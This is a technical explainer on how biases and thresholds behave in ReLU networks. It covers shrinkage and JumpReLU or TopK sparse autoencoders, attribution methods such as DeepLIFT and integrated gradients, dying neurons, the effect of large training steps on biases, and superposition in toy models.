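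Suppose a unit's weighted sum equals the strength of a feature when the feature is present, and lies anywhere up to 1 when it is absent. A bias of −1 removes all the false alarms, but it also turns strengths of 2, 4 and 10 into activations of 1, 3 and 9. These are too low by 50%, 25% and 10%, so no single factor can correct them all. Multiplying by 4/3 restores the 4 but gives 1.3 instead of 2 and 12 instead of 10. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses this conflict between removing false alarms and preserving strengths to argue for a different activation function.

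Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014) had noticed the problem ten years earlier in ordinary autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input. In *Zero-bias autoencoders and the benefits of co-adapting features*, they observed that the usual training methods tend to produce large negative biases. They explained this by the two jobs of a hidden neuron, selecting whether its weights take part in the reconstruction and setting how much they contribute. A negative bias helps with the selection but distorts the amount. They argued that this makes it hard for several neurons to work together, so the autoencoder does badly on data that vary in many independent ways.

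### Soft thresholding and shrinkage

The same subtraction appears in sparse coding, an older method that describes each data point as a combination of a few dictionary elements. It finds the amounts of each element that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the sum of those amounts. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) writes the penalty as 2λ times that sum, where λ controls the penalty's strength and no amount can be negative.

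With a single dictionary element, the solution takes a few lines. Let w be the element's direction, with length 1, and let a be the amount of it used to rebuild x. The quantity to minimise is

‖x − aw‖² + 2λa = ‖x‖² − 2a(w·x) + a² + 2λa

Its slope with respect to a is 2a − 2(w·x) + 2λ, which is zero when a = w·x − λ. Since a cannot be negative, the best choice is

a = max(0, w·x − λ)

A ReLU neuron with a bias of −λ computes exactly this operation, which is called soft thresholding. Soft thresholding also solves the problem for several elements at once if their directions are perpendicular. When the directions overlap, the best amount of one element depends on the others, and a single layer of ReLU neurons generally only approximates the solution.

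An L1 penalty makes the activations of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) too small even when a perfect reconstruction is possible. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give a minimal example in which an SAE with one unit has to reproduce the number 1, and its loss is the squared error plus a penalty equal to its activation. Outputting 1 gives a loss of 1, all of it from the penalty. Outputting 0.5 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.75, with 0.25 from the error and 0.5 from the penalty. This effect is called shrinkage, and statisticians had long known it from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty. In SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the reconstructions were too small overall, and that the problem grew with the penalty.

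The L1 penalty causes shrinkage because it grows with the size of the amounts. Suppose instead that each active element incurs a fixed penalty λ, whatever its size. Using an element at its full strength, w·x, then adds only λ, while leaving it out adds (w·x)² to the error. The best rule is hard thresholding, which keeps the element at full strength when w·x is above √λ and drops it otherwise. With λ = 6.25, the threshold is 2.5.

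### Cutting without subtracting

Several activation functions apply a hard threshold. Konda and colleagues used one that outputs w·x when w·x exceeds a threshold θ, and zero otherwise. In most of their experiments, θ was 1 for every neuron. After training, they switched to a plain ReLU with no bias, because they wanted sparse activity for learning but not for representing the images.

They tested the features on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. Their best network reached 64.1% accuracy, against 63.9% for an older type of autoencoder whose features they also read out without biases. So most of the benefit may come from dropping the biases after training, which is possible with any autoencoder. An older autoencoder classified images much better once they removed its biases, but they also replaced its S-shaped activation function with ReLU, so the improvement may not be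 due to the biases alone.

ProLU, which Glen Taggart proposed for SAEs in 2024, learns a separate threshold for each unit. It outputs w·x when both w·x and w·x + b are positive, and zero otherwise. The bias therefore affects whether the unit fires but not how strongly, and a positive bias has no effect.

A JumpReLU unit has both a bias b and a separate threshold θ. It outputs the pre-activation z = w·x + b if z is above θ, and zero otherwise. The unit therefore fires only when the weighted sum w·x exceeds θ − b, but θ is not subtracted from the output. For example, a unit with a bias of −0.5 and θ = 2 fires when w·x is above 2.5, and its output is then w·x − 0.5.

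Applied to the photos, ReLU and JumpReLU give these activations:

| Photo | Weighted sum | ReLU, b = −2.5 | JumpReLU, b = 0, θ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Car with seat cover | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Car | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |

JumpReLU keeps the cat's activation at full strength, but it also makes the activation for the car with the seat cover almost as strong. An input that only just crosses the threshold gives a weak activation with ReLU and a strong one with JumpReLU. This helps if most such inputs really contain the feature and hurts if most are false alarms.

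The threshold θ in JumpReLU is hard to train. Training normally follows the gradient, which measures how the error changes when a parameter changes slightly. A slight change in θ has no effect on an example unless its pre-activation is almost exactly θ, so the gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the average effect over many examples, using only those whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. Training then raises θ if keeping a unit active on those examples improves the reconstruction by less than the fixed penalty for an active unit, and lowers θ if the improvement is larger than the penalty.

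The same group had earlier built Gated SAEs, in which one calculation determines whether a unit is active and another sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the first calculation. When the two calculations share a direction, the result is equivalent to JumpReLU. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active units for a similar reconstruction.

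Fixing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of that improvement. When they froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and learned only a new scale and shift for each unit, the shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap remained. They concluded that Gated SAEs mainly learn better directions. The improvement did not clearly make the units easier to understand, since human raters who did not know which SAE each unit came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

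JumpReLU SAEs matched or beat Gated SAEs in tests on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. They had more units that fire on over 10% of tokens. Such units tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary. The tests left out ProLU because its reconstructions had been less accurate than those of Gated SAEs in earlier work.

### What current SAEs use

Many recent SAEs limit the number of active units directly. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so its units have no fixed threshold. A unit with a pre-activation of 2.2 may stay active on one input but be set to zero on another where more units exceed 2.2. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more units than others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how a BatchTopK SAE switches to a fixed threshold after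 training and, like JumpReLU, leaves the values above it unchanged.

Released SAEs use both approaches. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAEs for seven Qwen models, with either 50 or 100 active units per token. Llama Scope uses TopK, while Google's Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU. Standard ReLU SAEs are still used for comparison. For example, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests them alongside JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

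No method is best on every measure. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and report that BatchTopK gives better reconstructions than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU on how much the SAE harms the language model's predictions. TopK can also miss most features if the number of active units, K, is wrong. In one experiment they cite, on artificial data with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50.

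They also warn that an inactive SAE unit does not mean the information is absent, because a more specialised unit may carry it. For example, an animal unit might not activate on a cat if a separate cat unit already covers what the two concepts share. Similarly, when a ReLU neuron outputs zero, the network has not necessarily lost the information.

### Attribution at the threshold

Attribution methods divide the credit for a network's output among its inputs. Many of them start from the gradient of the output with respect to each input. For a ReLU neuron, this gradient equals the input's weight when the neuron fires and zero when it does not. With a bias of −2.5, the cat neuron therefore has a gradient of zero on every pixel of both a blank wall and the plain car, even though the car supplies 2.2 of the 2.5 needed to reach the threshold.

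A neuron can also affect the output by not firing. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output is 1 − h, where h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂). Raising both inputs from 0 to 1 lowers h from 1 to 0, which raises the output from 0 to 1. With both inputs at 1, the gradient is zero, and changing either input alone back to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither test shows that the inputs raised the output.

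Just above the threshold, the credit can be far too large. A common method multiplies each input by its gradient, which for a single linear neuron gives exactly what each input contributes to the weighted sum. Shrikumar and colleagues apply it to a ReLU neuron with one input x, a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. Three values of x show the problem:

| x | Activation | Gradient × input | Credit left for the bias |
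|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | −10 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | −10 |

When x rises from 9.9 to 10.1, the activation rises by only 0.1, but the credit for x jumps from 0 to 10.1. Two nearly identical images can therefore get very different attributions if only one of them crosses a neuron's threshold.

### Measuring from a reference

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method explains how the output differs from its value on a chosen reference input. The bias is the same for both inputs, so it cancels and gets no credit. For a ReLU, the method's Rescale rule multiplies the inputs' contributions by the change in activation divided by the change in pre-activation. With a reference of x = 0, x gets a credit of 0, 0.1 and 5 for the neuron in the table. These values equal the neuron's activations, so the jump disappears. In the network with output 1 − h, each input gets a credit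 of 0.5.

For the cat neuron, suppose whiskers contribute 2.0 and fur 1.0 to the weighted sum of 3.0. Gradient × input credits them with those same amounts, leaving −2.5 for the bias. Compared with a blank image, the activation rises by 0.5 and the pre-activation by 3.0, so DeepLIFT multiplies each contribution by 1/6, which gives whiskers 0.33 and fur 0.17. If the bias were zero, both methods would give 2.0 and 1.0.

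An earlier paper on DeepLIFT, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), makes a similar comparison with layer-wise relevance propagation, which in its basic form reduces to gradient × input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation give similar results when all the biases and reference inputs are zero. When biases are nonzero, relevance propagation can assign part of the credit to them instead of to the inputs. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that taking differences from a reference prevents this.

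The credit now depends on the reference. If the reference photo has enough whiskers to supply 1.5 and enough fur to supply 1.0, its weighted sum equals the threshold, so whiskers get all of the 0.5 and fur gets none. A plain car gets no credit compared with a blank image, because the neuron outputs zero for both, but it gets −0.5 compared with a cat. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference critical and suggest trying several. They used an all-black image for handwritten digits, and either typical letter frequencies or shuffled versions of the sequence for DNA.

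The Rescale rule can also give no credit to an input that affects the output. For example, the smaller of two positive numbers i₁ and i₂ equals i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂). For inputs of 5 and 3 and a reference of zero, the rule gives all the credit to the 3. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives each input a credit of 1.5.

Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient along a path from a starting point to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the input. For the neuron with a bias of −10, on the path from 0 to 15, the gradient is 0 for the first 10 units and 1 for the last 5, so x gets a credit of 5. The credit grows smoothly past the threshold, but the method needs many gradient calculations, and the user still has to choose the starting point.

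Integrated gradients also works poorly with JumpReLU. With a threshold of 2.5 and no bias, an input of 3.0 gives an activation of 3.0, but along the path from 0 the gradient is above zero only for the last 0.5. The method therefore credits the input with only 0.5 and misses the jump of 2.5 at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list this as a drawback of Gated SAEs, which have the same jump. Not subtracting the threshold makes activations more accurate but harder to trace back to the inputs with this method.

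### Giving the bias its share

Other methods give the bias a share of the credit. For a given input, each ReLU in a network either passes its pre-activation on or blocks it. With that pattern fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the biases, and the weights in that sum are the gradients. Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, write this as

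output = Σ (gradient × input) + Σ (gradient × bias)

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network. They credit an earlier method, Full-Gradient, with the formula. For the cat neuron it gives 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the shares add up exactly and nobody has to choose a reference.

The jump at the threshold remains, however, because the neuron's bias goes from no credit to its full share as soon as the neuron fires. A bias also does not belong to any pixel, so it is unclear where in an image to show its share. Full-Gradient enlarges maps from the network's inner layers to the size of the image, and Ruiz and colleagues criticise this for blurring edges and textures. Their own method separates positive, negative and irrelevant contributions, but must solve a new optimisation problem for each image.

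Guided backpropagation can produce a cleaner picture without giving a better explanation. It discards negative gradients at each ReLU, which can hide inputs that count against the output, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) discusses a more serious problem, which is that the method's maps stay much the same even after someone replaces the weights of later layers with random numbers. Such maps cannot explain what those layers contributed to the decision. DeepLIFT avoids this failure because of its rule for weighted sums, and a version without that rule failed as the theory predicted.

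## How training sets the bias

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight and bias slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. The gradient gives the direction of each adjustment, and the step size, or learning rate, controls how far each parameter moves.

### The bias gradient

Take one training input, and let δ be the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's activation rises. If δ is positive, the activation is too high. Raising the bias slightly raises the activation by the same amount if the neuron fires, and does nothing if it does not. Adding up over the training inputs gives

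gradient for b = sum of δ over the inputs on which the neuron fires

The gradient for the bias is the sum of the error signals δ across training examples. The gradient for a weight is the same sum with each δ multiplied by that weight's input. Each training step subtracts the gradient times the step size, so the bias falls if the activations are too high on balance and stops moving when the error signals cancel.

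For example, the whole network could be the neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5. If the loss is half the squared error, δ is the activation minus the target.

| Input | Activation | Target | Error | Contribution to the bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bias gradient is 0.4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the bias from −1.5 to −1.54. The weights become 0.95 and 0.96, and the loss falls from 0.13 to about 0.10. But the neuron should have fired on (1, 0), and its pre-activation there has dropped from −0.5 to −0.59. The largest error in the table had no effect on the update because the neuron did not fire on that input.

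Chaudhari and Moura use this property to describe training in networks where only the biases change. While every training input keeps the same activation code, training amounts to ordinary least squares, the method for fitting a straight line to data, with the codes as the data. When a bias moves far enough to switch a neuron on or off for some input, the least-squares problem changes. The network may be unable to fit some targets until this happens.

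### How neurons die

If a neuron doesn't fire on any training input, its bias and weights all have a gradient of zero. A single large step can put a neuron in this state. In the example above, a step size of 1 instead of 0.1 gives weights of 0.5 and 0.6 and a bias of −1.9. The largest weighted sum is now 1.6, so the neuron no longer fires on any of the three inputs. The loss has risen from 0.13 to 1.08, and gradient descent can no longer reduce it.

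This problem is known as the dying ReLU. *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization* (Shin and Karniadakis, 2019) shows that gradient training cannot revive a dead neuron in the first hidden layer, whose inputs are the data themselves. A dead neuron in a later layer may recover if earlier layers change its inputs. Shin and Karniadakis call such a neuron tentatively dead. They call a neuron permanently dead if no change in its inputs could revive it. For example, a later neuron with no positive weights and a negative bias is permanently dead, because the ReLU activations it receives are never negative and so cannot raise its weighted sum above zero.

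Weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, may not revive a dead neuron either. If it shrinks the neuron's weights and bias by the same factor, the sign of w·x + b stays the same on every input. If it shrinks only the weights, w·x is less able to offset a negative bias. Shrinking only the bias could eventually revive the neuron.

Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, studied the extreme case, in which a whole network outputs a constant. If the starting weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are zero, a neuron has an even chance of being silent on a given input. All N neurons in a layer are then silent with probability (1/2)^N, as long as the layer receives some signal. One layer that is silent on every input is enough to make the network constant, so with H hidden layers the probability that it starts out dead is at most

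1 − (1 − (1/2)^N)^H

With nine hidden layers, this limit is 92% for layers of two neurons and 0.9% for layers of ten. Lu and colleagues proved that the actual probability approaches 1 as the network gets deeper and 0 as it gets wider.

Lu and colleagues then trained networks with ten layers, two neurons wide, to compute |x|, which two ReLU neurons can represent exactly. With a common initialisation, 93.6% of 1,000 runs produced a network that outputs a constant, and 2.2% succeeded. Most of the constant networks were dead from the start, but 5.6% of all runs died during training. They also tried an asymmetric initialisation, in which each neuron after the first layer has one randomly chosen weight or bias that starts positive. This reduced the share of constant networks to 40.3% and raised the share of successes to 37.3%.

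Lu and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks are usually wide enough to avoid this complete collapse. Individual neurons can still die, though, and some neurons in trained language models never fire. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) distinguishes neurons that start dead from those that die during training, and cites evidence that small rewards in reinforcement learning raise the risk. For *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018), Douglas and Yu trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how often neurons fired. In layers without skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer, the rates were generally below 50% and tended to fall towards the output. A neuron that fires on only 5% of inputs still gets a gradient from them, so a low rate does not mean that it is dying.

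### Common remedies

Some remedies replace the activation function. Leaky ReLU, for example, outputs a small multiple of z, such as 0.01z, when z is negative. The gradient is then small but not zero, so the neuron can recover.

Some networks apply batch normalisation (BatchNorm) just before the ReLU. A neuron with a positive scale and a shift of zero then fires on part of every batch, unless its weighted sums in that batch are all equal. It can still stop firing if training makes the shift very negative.

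A third approach changes the starting values. Lu and colleagues did this, and *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) also proposes an initialisation that prevents neuron death. Starting every bias at a large positive value is simpler, but Lu and colleagues found that it prevented fewer dead networks than their own method and warned that it might make gradients grow uncontrollably.

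### Learning a single neuron

A bias can make a single neuron harder to train, even when that neuron could fit the data perfectly. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) used a target neuron to label the data and trained a second neuron to match it.

Without a bias, the second neuron's boundary passes through the origin. If the inputs are spread evenly through a ball centered on the origin, the neuron fires on half of them, whatever the direction of its weights, so some inputs can always change those weights during training. Earlier work had shown that in this case, training with very small steps reaches the target from almost any starting point. If the bias is negative enough, the boundary lies outside the ball and the neuron is dead. Vardi and colleagues proved that the gradient vanishes only at these dead settings, at the target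 itself, and when every parameter is zero.

A random starting bias can leave a neuron off for every input before training begins. Suppose every parameter starts at a random value between −1 and 1, and the inputs fill a ball of radius ε in d dimensions. The probability that the neuron never changes during training is then greater than 1/2 − ε√d, which is 40% for d = 100 and ε = 0.01. Because the inputs are so small, the sign of the bias largely determines whether the neuron fires.

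Starting the bias at zero avoids this, but training can still fail if the target rarely fires. In one of their examples, the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the target has a weight of 1 on the first input, zero on the others, and a bias of −(1 − 1/(2d²)). With d = 10, it fires only when the first input is above 0.995. In high dimensions, the neuron being trained has a nearly even chance of starting out inactive everywhere the target fires. Every input that activates it then has a target output of zero, so training lowers its activation but provides no information about the direction of the target's weights.

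In this example the failure adds little error, because a neuron that always outputs zero is almost as accurate as the target. It can add much more if half the data lie where the target fires.

Vardi and colleagues also showed that a neuron cannot die during training if it starts with a lower loss than a neuron that always outputs zero and the training steps are small enough. All dead settings have the same loss as the always-zero neuron, and under these conditions the loss never rises back to that level. They proved that the neuron then converges to the target. Small random weights and a zero bias give a low enough starting loss with probability close to 1 in high dimensions, provided the inputs are well spread and the target's bias is not too negative. The proof therefore leaves out targets that fire very rarely, which may be the most selective ones.

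Liu (2026), in *Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron*, tested a similar case with one input between −1 and 1. The target was max(0, x), and the network had one ReLU neuron, an outgoing weight and an output bias. The neuron's weights started at the correct values, and Liu varied the starting biases and the step size:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Neuron's bias starts below −1 | Neuron is dead, loss stays near 0.1 |
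| Neuron's bias starts above 1 | Neuron fires on every input, loss stays near 0.02 |
| Output bias starts at −1.1 | Loss reaches zero |
| Output bias starts at −1.2 | Neuron ends up firing on every input, loss stays near 0.02 |
| Output bias starts at −1, step size 0.2 | Loss reaches zero |
| Output bias starts at −1, step size 0.4 | Neuron dies, loss stays near 0.1 |

A neuron that fires on every input still gets a gradient, but the network can only fit a straight line. The best line has a loss of 1/48, about 0.02, and the gradient is zero once the network reaches it. An output bias of −1.2 leads to this result because it makes the output too low everywhere. Training then raises the neuron's activation until its boundary passes −1 and it fires on every input.

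With SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, training stalled for a long time before recovering. Liu suggests that gradually increasing the step size early in training, a common practice with language models, may help keep neurons from dying. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because a network with one neuron has no others to compensate if that neuron dies.

*Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that ReLU networks with biases learn much like linear networks early in training, even on nonlinear problems. The same resemblance appeared in image classification. It also finds that biases strengthen the network's preference for simple solutions and lead it to over-represent features associated with simple tasks.

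### Why a large step can make the bias negative

Large training steps can kill neurons, but they can also help neurons learn useful thresholds. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) studies a task where each example is a list of 200 numbers. One number, at a random position, contains a signal of +3 or −3, and the network has to predict the signal's sign. All 200 numbers also contain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The network trains on 300 examples.

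The network has two ReLU neurons for each position, one for positive values and one for negative values:

output = a⁺ Σ max(0, xᵢ + b) + a⁻ Σ max(0, −xᵢ + b)

All 400 neurons share the bias b, which starts at zero. The outgoing weights a⁺ and a⁻ start at small random values. Training can change only these three numbers.

A good network needs a negative bias to remove the noise. If b = 0, a⁺ = 1 and a⁻ = −1, the output is the sum of the 200 numbers. The signal contributes 3, while the noise at the other positions has a total spread of about 14. With b = −2, most of the noise falls below the threshold. This reduces the signal's average contribution to about 1.1 and the noise's spread to about 1.5, so the ratio of signal to noise more than triples.

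Ahn and colleagues found that small steps barely moved the bias, even though they took proportionally more of them. Their explanation starts from the early phase of training, when noise dominates the output, which is therefore nearly the same for every example:

output ≈ A × g(b), where A = d(a⁺ + a⁻)

Here d is 200, and g(b) is a neuron's average activation on noise, about 0.4 at b = 0. A constant output cannot separate positive labels from negative ones, so training pushes A towards zero. When A is small, a step of size η multiplies it by approximately

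1 − ηd²g(b)²/2

If this multiplier is between −1 and 1, A shrinks. If it is below −1, A overshoots zero and ends up further from it on the other side. Since g(0)² = 1/(2π), a network with b = 0 starts to overshoot in this way when η exceeds 8π/d², or about 0.00063.

The resulting oscillation drives the bias down. When A is positive, the output is too high, and lowering b brings it closer to zero. When A is negative, the output is too low, but lowering b still brings it closer to zero because it reduces the activations that make the output negative. Each swing therefore lowers b, which reduces g(b), until the multiplier is back above −1 and the oscillation dies out. This requires g(b) to fall to 2/(d√η) or less, which gives these predictions:

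| Step size | Multiplier at b = 0 | Predicted final bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0.92 | close to 0 |
| 0.00025 | 0.20 | close to 0 |
| 0.00079 | −1.5 | below −0.087 |
| 0.0025 | −7.0 | below about −0.49 |

When the step size is below the boundary, A settles before the bias has moved far, and the final bias is of order 1/d². In experiments with the actual network, the bias fell noticeably at a step size of 0.0025 but not at 0.00025 or 0.000025. The change was sharp near the predicted boundary, and larger steps also improved accuracy on new examples.

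This is an example of the edge of stability, a pattern that Cohen and colleagues described in 2021. Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable when the loss's largest curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η. In many networks, this curvature rises during training until it reaches about that limit and then stays near it. In this model, the curvature at A = 0 is d²g(b)²/2, so lowering the bias brings it back under the limit.

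The proof applies to the simplified formula, which closely matches the real network only early in training. In the model, each neuron's input position is also set correctly from the start. Ahn and colleagues trained a larger version, with 100 inputs and 2,000 neurons, that also had to learn the directions. The bias again fell further with a large step than with a small one, but they did not prove why in that case.

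### The same pattern in an image network

Ahn and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to distinguish two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. They used the whole training set at every step, without weight decay or momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The median bias in the last convolutional layer fell steadily while the loss and the network's average output oscillated, much as in the small model. When they trained on all ten classes with small batches, larger steps also produced more negative biases.

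These runs show that the pattern is not limited to three-parameter networks, but they do not test the 8π/d² boundary, which comes from the small model's structure. They also do not show that oscillation caused the biases to fall. The median covers a single layer and does not give the firing rates, which in a standard ResNet-18 also depend on BatchNorm and on the signal that a skip connection adds before the last ReLU.

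A large step can also produce thresholds that hurt performance. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, trained two-layer networks with large steps and found that many neurons fired on very few inputs but had large weights, which they call neural shattering. A neuron that rarely fires adds little to the overall curvature, so it can have large weights without making training unstable. In high dimensions, it is easy to find a direction that separates a few data points from the rest, and neurons can use such directions to fit those points individually.

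In one of their experiments, the mean squared error was about 1.105 without weight decay and 0.055 with it. Rare firing is a sign of overfitting in this experiment, but in the task that Ahn and colleagues used, a higher threshold removes noise. A low firing rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the threshold is removing noise or the network has overfit.

### The same behaviour with different thresholds

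A neuron's threshold therefore depends on its starting value and how training went, as well as on the data. In the wide networks that Chaudhari and Moura studied, each bias moves less during a fixed period of training as the layer gets wider, so most thresholds stay close to their random starting points. Some researchers start biases at −1 to encourage neurons that respond to a single feature.

Weight decay changes the balance too. If it adds a penalty of λb²/2 to the loss, the bias gradient gains a term, λb. At the end of training, the error signals on the inputs that activate the neuron then sum to −λb instead of zero. For a negative bias, this sum is positive, so the activations are still too high on balance. The penalty keeps the threshold lower than the errors alone would make it. Many training setups apply weight decay only to the weights, which removes this effect on the bias.

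Two networks can compute the same function with different thresholds. Shin and Karniadakis give an example in which the output must equal the input x, which lies between −1 and 1. One network computes max(0, x + 1) − 1, with a neuron that fires on every input above −1. Another computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), with one neuron that fires on positive inputs and one that fires on negative inputs. Both are exactly right on all the data, but someone reading their neurons would find separate detectors for positive and negative numbers only in the second network.

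## Negative biases and single-feature neurons in small models

Researchers can work out how much of the interference in superposition a negative bias can remove in small models trained on artificial data, because they choose the features and know which are present in each input.

### Interference in the ReLU output model

Elhage and colleagues studied a model that compresses n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then recovers them. Each feature is usually absent, with a strength of 0, and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1. Feature i has a direction Wᵢ, which is a list of m numbers. The model multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a point h. It then estimates the strength of each feature j with a ReLU:

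output j = max(0, Wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

If features are rare, most inputs that contain any feature contain only one. Suppose that only feature i is active, with strength 1, so that h = Wᵢ. If all features are equally important, the loss is

(1 − max(0, ‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ max(0, Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first part is the benefit term, which shrinks as the model recovers feature i more accurately. The second is the interference term, which counts everything the other outputs wrongly report. Both have a bias inside the ReLU.

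In a linear model with no biases, the interference term would be the sum of (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², so any overlap between two directions, positive or negative, would increase the loss. Elhage and colleagues explain that such a model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss when only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the negative result into zero. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. For example, an overlap of 0.2 with a bias of −0.2 gives an output of zero.

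The same negative bias also lowers the output for the feature that is active. The model can compensate by lengthening that feature's vector, but this increases its overlaps with the other features' vectors. When no feature is active, output j is max(0, bⱼ), so a positive bias produces an error on every empty input.

Superposition without positive overlaps is limited to 2m feature directions in m dimensions. In two dimensions, the limit is four directions, arranged like the arms of a cross. This arrangement needs no bias, but it fails when two opposite features are active at equal strength, because they cancel and h is zero.

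### Five features in two dimensions

A fifth feature makes some positive overlap unavoidable. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours then overlap by 0.309 and the other pairs by −0.809. With biases of zero, a lone feature at full strength correctly gives an output of 1, but the outputs for its two neighbours are each 0.309 when they should be 0.

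A negative bias can remove these false outputs. Let L be the squared length of each direction and b the bias of each output. A lone feature should give 1 and its neighbours should give 0, so

L + b = 1
0.309L + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.691L = 1, so L = 1.447 and b = −0.447. With these values, the model recovers any lone feature of strength 1 exactly, and no other output fires.

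It can still go wrong when two features are active. With the features numbered in order around the pentagon, the outputs are:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Outputs 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, both are detected, but their outputs are 45% too high. When features 1 and 3 are active together, each adds 0.447 to the weighted sum for feature 2, which lies between them. The bias removes only one of these contributions, so feature 2 fires at 0.447 even though it is absent. Features 1 and 3 also suppress each other, so neither is detected.

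If each feature is independently active in 5% of inputs, about 20% of inputs have exactly one active feature, and only about 1% have two active features that are not neighbours. These failures matter less as features become rarer.

No choice of bias would fix the last row. The weighted sum for feature 1 is 0.276 when features 1 and 3 are active, but 0.447 when only feature 2 is active. Any threshold low enough to detect feature 1 in the first case also causes a false alarm in the second. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the general rule that changing a bias can reveal differences the ReLU has clipped to zero, but cannot change the order of the weighted sums. A bias can therefore separate the inputs perfectly only if every input with the feature has a higher weighted sum than every input without it.

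That paper also tested outputs that a negative bias had kept at zero, in models where pairs of features point in opposite directions. Restoring the bias made many, but not all, of the hidden features detectable again. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the pre-activation did not pass the paper's control tests. Taking absolute values reverses the order of negative pre-activations, so −0.3 ranks above −0.1.

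### When features vary in strength

A bias of −0.447 is exact only for features at full strength. At a strength of 0.5 the output is 0.276, and below 0.309 it is zero. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived the loss for inputs with exactly one active feature, whose strength is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Their pentagon has a squared length of 1.370 and a bias of −0.282. The last column below gives the squared error, added up over the five outputs and averaged over all strengths:

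| Squared length | Bias | Output at strength 1 | Output at strength 0.5 | Neighbour's false output at strength 1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| 1.447 | −0.447 | 1 | 0.276 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1.370 | −0.282 | 1.088 | 0.403 | 0.141 | 0.016 |

The pentagon in the last row allows some false firing in return for better estimates of weak features, and this halves the error. How negative the bias should be also depends on how many features share the space. Chen, Lau and colleagues give a bias of 0 for four features in a square and −0.618 for six in a hexagon.

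A very negative bias can also mean that the model does not represent a feature at all. In some reported solutions, an output's bias is so low that the output never fires, and a model with room for four features represents only three. Some of the reported training runs ended in such solutions.

### Features that occur together

These calculations treat interference as noise, which is reasonable if features occur independently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) considers correlated features, for which interference can be useful evidence. In one of its models, the feature "Christmas" gives an output of only 0.2 when it appears alone, instead of the correct value of 1. In 81% of the test samples that contain "Christmas", interference from the other features improves the estimate.

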